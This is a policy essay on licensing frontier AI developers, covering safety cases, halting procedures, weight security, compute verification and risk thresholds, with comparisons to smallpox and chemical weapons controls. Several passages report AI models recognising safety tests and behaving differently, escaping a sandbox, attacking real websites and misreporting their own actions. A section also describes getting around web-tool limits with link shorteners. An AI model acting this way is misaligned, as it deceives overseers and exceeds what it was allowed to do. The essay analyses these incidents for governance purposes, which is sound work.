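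The best argument for licensing many developers is the fear of concentrated power. The AI Futures Project thinks that if companies kept racing and succeeded in aligning their AIs, a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, argues that societies with many centres of power have proved more resilient, and that anyone who wants to concentrate AI needs extremely strong evidence. Naam accepts that spreading AI among many developers will lead to accidents and malicious use, a position that is reasonable only if people can recover from each accident.

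Plan A relies on the ceiling to prevent accidents too large to recover from, but whoever sets the ceiling has power over every company beneath it. Dozens of developers in many countries would depend on decisions by the US and Chinese governments. Other governments would get a share of the benefits but less say than a vote would give them.

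## Writing the licence conditions

An authority that issues licences has to write down what a licensee must do to get one and keep it. Khan points out that the obligations listed in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for regulation form a sequence, with prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. Licence conditions also depend on earlier steps. For example, an inspector can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold until experts have set the threshold and built a test for it.

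*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which plans for a single project under the US government, suggests four kinds of checkpoint: before pre-training, after pre-training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets any additional access to systems, data or computing power. At each one, the technical staff would present a safety case to a board of technical experts, and work would continue only if a supermajority approved. A scheme for companies would need another checkpoint before public release.

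### Before and during training

Before training, a licensee should have to show that the run would be safe even if the model turned out more capable than expected. Someone could steal half-trained weights, and a strong enough model might copy itself to outside computers. The evidence at this stage is therefore mostly about who can reach the chips, what connections the computers have, and how quickly staff can stop the run. The regulator's engineers would check the licensee's plan for the run. Refusal is easiest at this point because there are no new weights to guard or destroy.

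*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that, once training starts, staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. In 2025 OpenAI's policy set that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, those policies would produce six, three and two rounds of testing respectively. A licence should set the same factor for every developer and require reports well before a model reaches the level at which work has to stop.

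Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by telling one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not talk them out of acting. Whoever called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

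A saboteur could abuse the power to halt a run, so *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also considers letting staff only request a halt, which would be slower in an emergency. False alarms are fairly cheap. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, halting a run on 100,000 chips for an hour wastes $200,000, a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model. An outside regulator could also give its inspectors the power to halt runs.

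### Internal use, release and afterwards

A licensee should have to list the tasks and permissions it wants to give a finished model, and say who will monitor the model's work, before using it to write code, run experiments or guard the company's own network. The board or regulator could then approve some uses and refuse others. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, concentrates on AI that does AI research, because such research could make any fixed safety standard out of date. Under its proposal, developers would report to the federal government every quarter on how much of this research they have automated and how people oversee it, and would report any material change within four business days.

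Before release, the licensee has to show that it is safe to give the public, including criminals, access to the model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models at this stage. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes releasing models in tiers, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get them first. Tiered release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model can find, but it also lets officials hand out valuable early access as a favour.

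After release, the licensee must report incidents, and a badly chosen definition of "incident" can excuse it from reporting important ones. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI systems in use better than the frontier models behind them, and an incident that does no physical damage may not count. In its guidelines, the European Commission tries to close part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. A licence could avoid the problem by requiring reports of near misses, such as a model getting around a restriction without harming anyone.

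American developers have already promised to meet some of these conditions. In September 2026, President Trump and leading technology executives signed an accord that *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes as covering four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a path towards self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it would not lose a licence.

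### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms rely on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a safety case might work for a frontier model. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

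Suppose a licensee claims that nobody without laboratory training can use its new model to make a biological weapon that kills a thousand people.

1. **Scope.** The licensee says where the claim holds. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers, and a second AI flags suspicious requests to staff. The sketch leaves room for a year of better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.
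2. **Objective.** The licensee says how safe is safe enough. The sketch treats a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least a thousand people as unacceptable.
3. **Argument.** The licensee breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it. Here they might be that novices fail at certain steps without expert help, that the tests cover those steps, that the model does not help novices past them, and that the model was really trying during the tests.
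4. **Evidence.** Each smaller claim needs its own support. Biologists could identify the difficult steps, and a trial could compare novices with and without the model on harmless substitute tasks. Outside testers could try to get more help out of the model than ordinary users would.
5. **Review.** Someone independent of the developer attacks the argument. If the biologists overlooked a step, the claim fails even if the licensee ran every test honestly.

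Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, because it depends on the model being too weak to do the harm. Once a model can give dangerous help, the licensee has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from getting that help. For harm the model might cause by itself, the licensee could also argue that the model would not choose to cause it. Nobody yet knows how to make either argument reliably for much more capable systems.

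Critics of safety cases in other industries say these documents create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. For AI, the strongest reason to require one is that the developer has to write down its assumptions, so outsiders can find any that are wrong.

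### Protecting the weights

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. A licence that requires protection against this kind of theft therefore leaves part of the work to the licensing government, which may have to vet staff, share intelligence about planned attacks and help guard the site. If the government refuses, private companies may be unable to qualify, however much they spend.

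The strongest technical measure is an air gap, meaning complete isolation from outside networks, which MAGIC's designers also wanted. Staff bring data in on storage devices that guards have checked, and nothing leaves without inspection. An air gap makes theft harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant was not connected to the internet. Someone probably carried the worm in on a USB drive.

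Isolation also conflicts with other conditions a designer may want. Nobody can switch off an isolated data centre remotely, which is why the president's order in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has to go through a person on site. Foreign governments that wanted off switches would need their own people there too. A licensee also can't serve customers from an isolated building, so releasing a model means copying its weights to connected computers, which need separate security rules.

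Staff with access to the weights can defeat most of these measures. A licence can require background checks, a limit on how many people have access, and approval from two people for every copy. In a consortium, each member state would also have to trust the others' security clearances. The rules need to cover AI agents as well. An agent that maintains the site's software may have wider access than any employee, and a background check can't show whether it is trustworthy.

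### Organisation inside the licensee

A technician may notice a danger long before an outside inspector does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven features for passing such warnings up and acting on them: reporting channels, procedures for halting, a board with binding authority, auditors and risk monitors, a team that follows rivals' progress, a project to develop ways to verify international agreements, and a plan for using AI in research. Under the research plan, the board would limit what AI systems may do by themselves, and human oversight would increase as AI sped up the work.

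The emergency channel would copy CRITIC, the US government's system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, a three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command would review the complaint, as at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, whereas many government dissent channels only pass complaints on.

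A company could adopt all of this too, but its board answers to shareholders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that Congress give the project's board legal power to refuse a training run. A private licensee's board would need similar protection, or the regulator would have to make the decision itself.

### What inspectors can find out

Martin and Kelly, two legal scholars, argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that developers can work under constraints that others can verify, report and independently audit. A useful test for each licence condition is therefore whether an outsider could check it. For example, an inspector can check whether a data centre has an outside connection, but not whether a company has a good safety culture.

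*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would station a team of federal examiners inside each leading developer, with full access to its buildings and models. The idea comes from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and from the Pentagon's practice of keeping staff in weapons factories. Resident examiners can see whether people follow procedures, check that a test took place as described, and question engineers who seem nervous. But they can't determine a model's intentions by inspecting its weights, and after years in the same offices they may come to share the licensee's point of view.

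Records of chip use can show how much computing went to each job. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the amount and allocation of computing power can be verified now or in the near future. But a small error in the records could hide a large training run. If a licensee has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and its records are accurate to within 2 percent, as many as 20,000 chips could be unaccounted for. At 30 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than the estimate for training Claude Opus 4.

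To check that the records describe the real training run, inspectors could rerun parts of it. The licensee would save copies of the model as it trained and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors would then choose pieces of the run at random, repeat them and compare the results. If the licensee had falsified a fraction f of the pieces and the inspectors checked k of them, the chance of catching it would be

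1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the pieces were false, 300 checks would catch the licensee about 95 percent of the time. In a run of 100,000 equal pieces, those checks would repeat only 0.3 percent of the work. Small rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison, and the method can't detect a second run that the licensee left out of its records.

Expiring cryptographic licences would let an authority control the chips themselves. The authority would sign a digital message stating a chip's identity, a serial number and the number of operations the chip may perform. The chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and stop at zero unless it received a new message. The serial number would prevent anyone from reusing a message. Staff could carry the messages in by hand, so this would work even for chips not connected to any outside network.

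An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed performs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations in 30 days. A training run the size of Grok 4's, spread across 100,000 H100s, would therefore need seven monthly licences per chip. The authority would learn how much computation the chips had done, but not what they were computing. The chips would need new, tamper-resistant parts, and a thief with the authority's signing key could issue licences to anyone.

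| Method | Can reveal | Can miss | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Whether staff follow procedures, and who has access | Undeclared sites, and what a model will do later | Normal in banking and nuclear power, proposed for American AI developers |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres and their rough size | What the chips compute | States can use them now |
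| Records of chip use | How much computing went to each job | Unregistered chips | Possible now or soon |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the declared run matches its records | Runs left out of the records | Research |
| Expiring chip licences | How much of its allowance a chip has used | What the allowance paid for | Research |

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify each other's compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but might be able to after about five years of serious effort. They suggest installing special-purpose checking devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, which both sides would verify, to examine secret material without exposing it.

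They think a joint project is easier to check, even today, because such institutions normally give their members enough information to see how shared resources are used. A consortium's members could therefore monitor their own project before they could reliably monitor everyone else. This complicates an exclusive licence, whose value depends on outsiders staying below the licensing threshold.

### Suspending or ending a licence

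The regulator's response should depend on how quickly the danger might grow. It should stop a training run within minutes of a suspicious result, while it might fine a licensee for a late report. Hiding a test result or refusing to admit inspectors is a reason to revoke the licence, because the regulator can no longer believe what the licensee reports. Third Way wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. ARI would have the government go to court to halt a model's development, internal use or outside use. A court protects the licensee from an arbitrary official, but a dangerous training run might finish before the judge rules, so inspectors would still need the power to halt a run briefly.

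The licensee still has the model after revocation, so the licence should specify who takes charge of the weights. Inspectors should stay until every known copy is sealed or destroyed. The licence should also specify what happens to customers. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, the regulator might let them keep using it under supervision but forbid further training.

The length of a licence determines what happens if the authority does nothing. Work continues under a permanent licence but stops under one that expires every month, so a deadlocked board or an unfilled post could shut down the whole top tier. Monthly chip licences would enforce the stop automatically. Someone who fears an uncontrolled model more than a delay may welcome that, but the statute should state the choice explicitly, because an authority could impose a de facto ban by not responding to renewal applications.

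### Prescribed measures and required outcomes

A condition can prescribe a measure, such as an air gap or a particular test. It can also require an outcome, such as a very low chance of catastrophe, and let the licensee decide how to achieve it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* takes the first approach. It proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with fixed safeguards for each level, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Safety cases take the second approach.

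Prescribed measures are easier to enforce, and a licensee knows in advance whether it complies. But Buhl and colleagues warn that the rules may become outdated and give developers no reason to do more than the rules require. If the licence names a test, developers can train their models to pass it. A model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test, and the company will still have met the condition. Because the field changes every few months, six-month-old safeguards may already protect against the wrong danger.

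A required outcome avoids this but may be impossible to prove. If a system runs for T years without a catastrophe, we can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/T. Showing by experience alone that a model met the limit of one in ten million a year would therefore take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. American nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem, because they require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate this by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

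The licensee has to rely on an argument instead, and the argument may be wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, the licensee must also show that such an ability would cause a catastrophe less than once in 100,000 years. A regulator that applies the numerical limit literally will probably refuse every applicant. It could accept a standard set of tests as proof, but the condition would then prescribe a measure again instead of an outcome.

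Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better than detailed rules where experts don't know which precautions work. By the same reasoning, a licence should prescribe measures where experts do know, as with much of physical security and record-keeping, and require safety cases for the model's behaviour. The regulator should also publish in advance what evidence it would accept. If it can't describe any, legislators should debate the condition as a ban.

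### When the owners appoint the inspectors

A state that owns part of the licensee has a reason to want lenient inspectors. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would own most of the project, so if an American inspector stopped a training run, the inspector's own government would lose money and perhaps its lead over China. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress passed a law in 1974 to separate the two jobs.

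Inspectors from several owners would watch one another, which helps against some kinds of cheating. For example, a Japanese inspector has a strong reason to report Americans who are secretly copying the weights. But if a safety problem would delay the whole project, all the owners lose by reporting it, so adding inspectors from more owners does not help.

The treaty could therefore use two teams. Inspectors from the owners would look for theft and secret work, while a separate body drawn from states without shares would judge safety. Its members could serve fixed terms, with a budget the owners can't cut, and any member could stop a run until the owners voted in public to restart it. Finding states without a stake may be difficult because MacAskill's plan offers nearly every country a share of the profits, so the safety inspectors' independence would have to come more from their terms of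 employment than from their nationality.

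## Testing whether any developer could meet the conditions

Before a licensing law takes effect, a legislature can check whether any developer could qualify or whether the law would be a ban in practice. The check requires only the text of the conditions and current answers to four questions about each one.

### Four questions for each condition

1. Is there a test that experts outside the company accept? Two inspectors who look for a network connection will agree on the result. Tests of a model's behaviour are much less settled. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the view of Britain's AI safety institute that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.
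2. Does any developer pass the test today? The answer should name the developer and the evidence. If the only evidence is the company's own assurance, the answer is "unknown".
3. What would someone have to discover before a developer could pass? Sometimes the answer is nothing, because the condition only costs money. If nobody can describe the missing discovery, nobody can estimate how long the ban would last.
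4. Who decides when the evidence is unclear, and may the work continue in the meantime?

Drafters easily overlook what should happen when an audit is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes audit every model above a compute threshold, with no exemption for an international laboratory. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and states must pause its development if the institutes determine that it does. But an institute may be neither convinced that a model is safe nor sure that it is dangerous. In that case, the first rule suggests that development should stop, while the second lets it continue. With today's tests, most hard cases would be inconclusive in this way, so the treaty could work as a licence or as a ban depending on which rule officials followed.

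A single impossible condition blocks every applicant. A scheme can also block everyone when each condition is possible, because the same developer has to meet them all. If ten companies each fail a different one of ten conditions, nine companies pass each condition but none gets a licence. If a developer has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of ten unrelated conditions, it has about an 11 percent chance of meeting all ten. With five such developers, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 43 percent.

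### How many trials a numerical limit requires

Suppose a licence allows a model to exceed its instructions in fewer than one task in 10,000. An assessor gives the model n independent tasks and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the assessor needs that chance to be 5 percent or less:

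(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The table adds two costs, on the assumption that a trial costs $10 to run and a person needs ten minutes to review it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Cost of running them | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | 2.5 working years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30 million | 250 working years |
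| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $300 million | 2,500 working years |

A large developer could afford what the first two rows require. For the third, it would probably use AI reviewers, which the assessor would also have to test.

To be likely to pass, the model also has to fail much less often than the limit allows. A model that fails once in 20,000 tasks has half the failure rate allowed in the first row, yet it would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 percent chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about one in 285,000, or one twenty-eighth of the limit. The regulator could instead allow one failure and require about 47,000 trials, which would raise the chance of passing to 32 percent for a model that fails once in 20,000 tasks.

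A limit on failures per task can also permit a great deal of harm. If customers give a model a billion tasks a year, a limit of one failure per million tasks allows 1,000 failures a year. A regulator might accept that for wrongly submitted web forms, but not for attacks on hospitals.

### When trials prove little

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. In December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that, according to OpenAI, newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, only the tenth is informative, and the assessor needs 300,000 trials instead of 30,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The assessor usually doesn't know how often the model recognises a test.

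Models can also mistake reality for a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Anthropic's model Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Those runs can't show what the models would have done if they had known the targets were real.

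The same search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, which would satisfy every row of the table. But presumably very few of those transcripts combined a hacking task with a live connection, and the rate among those must have been far higher. A licence therefore has to define which tasks count as trials, or a developer can meet almost any limit by adding harmless tasks.

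Assessors cannot run repeated trials of a failure that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. A model might also fail only when it has a real opportunity, such as access to its own weights and to unguarded computers, which no responsible assessor would give it. Assessors can instead count smaller events, such as escapes from a test environment. But they then need an argument that connects those events to the catastrophe, and they have no past catastrophes to check it against.

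### Risk limits for reactors and for AI

Nuclear regulators have used numerical risk goals for decades. The American limit on core damage, which Scholefield and colleagues cite as an example, covers accidents that may hurt no one outside the plant, so American regulators also set a stricter goal for large releases of radioactivity from new reactor designs. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, sets both a limit and a stricter objective for accidents that kill at least 100 people.

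| Event | Highest acceptable rate per year |
|---|---|
| Core damage at an American reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large release from a new American reactor | 1 in a million |
| Accident at a British nuclear site that kills 100 or more: limit | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same accident: objective | 1 in 10 million |
| Event caused by an AI system that kills 1,000 or more, in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues | 1 in 10 million |

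Operating experience can't confirm even the loosest of these figures. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Even without a single meltdown, that record would have shown with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below one in 6,700 reactor-years. There have been five meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. Regulators therefore rely on estimates that engineers build up part by part.

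Most of the "risk thresholds" that Scholefield and colleagues review are amounts of training compute: 10²¹ FLOP in one proposed treaty, 10²³ in a second, by Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ in a third, and 10²⁵ in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint laboratory to exceed 10²³, and would cap that laboratory at 2.5 × 10²⁵. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* uses words such as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" instead. None of these thresholds gives a probability of harm. They determine which models must be examined or are prohibited, but not how safe an examined model has to be. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes require proof that risks stay below quantified levels, but the only level they cite is the one for reactors.

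A designer who wants a numerical risk threshold could copy the British structure, which has a limit and a lower objective. An operator whose risk is above the limit can't normally expect permission. One whose risk is between the limit and the objective may operate if it reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Buhl and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration. Used as a hard limit, it would be a hundred times stricter than Britain's limit for nuclear sites, and nobody knows how to calculate the risk it would restrict.

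### What went wrong in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evidence against themselves in 2026, so the second question can be answered for some likely conditions. In July, a safety evaluation at OpenAI turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). The next month, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing it. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

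In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so the bar could be met, at least in OpenAI's own judgement.

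Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in its reports of July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who told *Fortune* that the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable.

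The table applies the questions to five conditions that a strict licence might contain.

| Condition | Accepted test | Who would have failed in 2026 | What a pass would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never exceeds its authorisation | None | OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Astra), Anthropic | Perhaps no discovery would be enough |
| The model reports its own actions truthfully | None; companies use their own | OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Better training and better tests |
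| Models under test cannot reach outside computers | Inspection of the network | OpenAI, Anthropic | Money and care |
| The developer reports every incident within a week | Comparison of dates | Anthropic, in the Philadelphia case | Faster detection |
| Independent reviewers give at least a C for readiness for catastrophic failures | Published grades | All nine companies that the reviewers graded | Plans that the reviewers find convincing |

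The grades in the last row come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The best grade for existential safety was D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. A licence that required a C in all six of the index's domains would have admitted no company, and one that required a D would have admitted at most three. Overall scores were higher. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists Anthropic at 2.66, OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, out of 4.3.

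These grades are weaker evidence than the incidents. Seven outside reviewers based them largely on published documents and a survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. A company that publishes little may be safer than its grade suggests. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, even the companies that responded got low marks for existential safety, which suggests that no developer has yet shown outsiders a convincing plan.

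OpenAI and Anthropic look worse in the table partly because they disclosed more. A regulator that punished every disclosed failure would discourage developers from looking hard for failures. For the second question, silence from the other companies should count as "unknown", not as a pass.

In most of these cases the company itself decided what to do. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that there is no independent market yet for checking them. Liu quotes some readers of OpenAI's August announcement who asked how an outsider could tell a safety pause from an excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI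 safety* (2026) thought both Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. If the developer decides doubtful cases itself, even a very demanding condition will rarely stop it for long.

### Why a condition may be out of reach

If a developer could meet a condition with a hundred times its present budget, the obstacle is cost. Monitoring is expensive but affordable, since Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that it takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. Proving a failure rate below one in a billion by trials alone would cost $30 billion at $10 a trial, which might exclude everyone. A legislature can address this obstacle by paying part of the cost, allowing cheaper evidence or accepting that only the richest developers will qualify.

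More money won't help developers meet a condition if nobody knows how to meet it. OpenAI had plenty of money, talent and commercial reasons to make GPT-6.1 Astra reliable, but the model was still less honest than its predecessor. A condition like this will hold up licences until researchers find a method. The law should then specify what research applicants may do while they wait, because some of it may need models as capable as the ones they want permission to build.

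No discovery could make some conditions possible to meet, because words such as "never" and "cannot" demand certainty. If a model must never exceed its authorisation, one unauthorised use of a link shortener would break the rule just as an attack on a company would. A drafter could instead require that fewer than one task in 10,000 lead to an unauthorised change to an outside system, and that staff learn of suspicious activity within 30 minutes, the target that OpenAI set for its new monitoring. A developer could support a claim to meet these conditions with 30,000 trials free of such changes and a log of alerts, provided the model can't recognise the trials. Wording was also a problem for *Taking control*. Scholefield and colleagues note that its proposal would ideally make developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but that it concedes nobody can do so and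 falls back on broader risk assessments.

Rewording a condition can also weaken it until it no longer protects anyone. A limit of one error in 10,000 tasks makes sense when people can repair the errors. For a failure that could kill millions, a drafter may want near-certainty, and should then say openly that no known evidence could provide it.

### Should the law contain conditions that nobody can meet?

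Proponents of strict conditions answer that developers shouldn't build a system they can't show is safe. No regulator would license a reactor because its designers found the safety analysis too difficult. *Taking control* places the burden of proof on AI developers for the same reason. On this view, the law is working even if no developer gets a license, and relaxing a condition because no one meets it would defeat its purpose.

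The critics object that impossible conditions hide a ban from public debate. Legislators who propose a ban have to defend it to people who would lose jobs, investments or a hoped-for medical treatment, and explain how it might end. If they pass a licensing law instead, they can leave an agency to refuse every application and blame the applicants. Voters who support government approval of new models have not necessarily agreed to stop their development.

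Both arguments can be right, because one is about whether anyone should build the system and the other is about who openly made that decision. A legislature could satisfy both by publishing its answers to the four questions with the bill and requiring the authority to update them every year. If the answer to the second question were "nobody", members would know they were voting to stop the work for now. Proponents would lose by this only if they needed votes from members who would refuse to support a ban.

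## How strict licensing has worked in practice

Governments have restricted dangerous or contested work to a few permitted parties before. The controls on smallpox virus, chemical weapons agents, and research cannabis, and the American controls on AI releases in the summer of 2026, are better comparisons than the Baruch Plan, which never took effect, or Intelsat, which provided an ordinary commercial service.

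### Smallpox virus at two laboratories

Dozens of laboratories once kept samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. WHO persuaded most laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by 1984 only two known collections remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when it moved to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

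Under WHO's rules, no laboratory outside the two approved sites may hold the live smallpox virus or more than 20 percent of its genome. A committee set up in 1999 oversees all research with the live virus, the safety inspections at both sites and the distribution of viral DNA, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO slides on the 2020–2023 research programme list genome sequencing and better diagnostic tests. Work with the live virus also helped developers produce two antiviral drugs, tecovirimat and brincidofovir, which American regulators approved in 2018 and 2021.

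The Assembly meant this permission to end, but the collections still exist 27 years after the first deadline for destroying them. It first set that deadline at 30 June 1999, then let the laboratories keep both collections until 2002 at the latest. When the research was still unfinished in 2002, the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary" retention without a fixed end date. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) recounts that the Assembly asked in 2007 for a major review and reaffirmed its earlier decisions in 2011. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, with another review planned by 2029.

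The case for keeping the two smallpox collections has changed. In 2014, Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues argued that more vaccine research was necessary because synthetic biology made it possible to recreate the virus, according to The Scientist. Three years later, Canadian scientists revealed that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA. If others can rebuild smallpox, destroying the two collections achieves less. But this argument doesn't indicate when the collections could ever be destroyed, and the people making it often work at the laboratories permitted to keep the virus.

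Inspectors are supposed to visit each smallpox repository every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list eight inspections in Atlanta and seven at VECTOR since 2009, with none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that includes the pandemic. WHO (2026) found nothing in Atlanta this spring that needed immediate correction. These visits cover only declared stocks. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus.

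The arrangement is a ban for every laboratory except the CDC and VECTOR, which have a narrow licence that has proved very hard to end. Assembly resolutions don't legally bind the United States or Russia, and WHO can't destroy what those two governments hold.

### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans all chemical weapons. Its strictest controls apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses. States may still make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. For example, defence laboratories need real nerve agent to test gas masks, and one of the nitrogen mustards is also a cancer drug.

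The treaty's annex on verification sets the quantities:

| Where | Permitted purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year |
| A single small-scale facility | All four | Within the national tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres, and no more than 500 litres in all, not counting vessels of 5 litres or less |
| One other facility | Protection | 10 kilograms a year |
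| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine and pharmaceuticals | 10 kilograms a year each |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine and pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 grams a year each, with no declaration or international inspection |

Each government approves its own facilities. Britain's small-scale facility is at Porton Down, where government scientists test protective equipment and detectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that a facility has declared its production correctly and stayed within the limits. A state must give the OPCW 180 days' notice before opening a new facility and 30 days' notice before sending any of these chemicals to another member. States can't send them to non-members.

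The OPCW has no power to refuse a facility that meets the rules. A state that wants to test gas masks doesn't have to persuade a rival's diplomats that the work is worthwhile, and a deadlocked committee can't stop it. The rules also set numerical limits, such as 100 litres for a vessel, which leave inspectors little to argue about.

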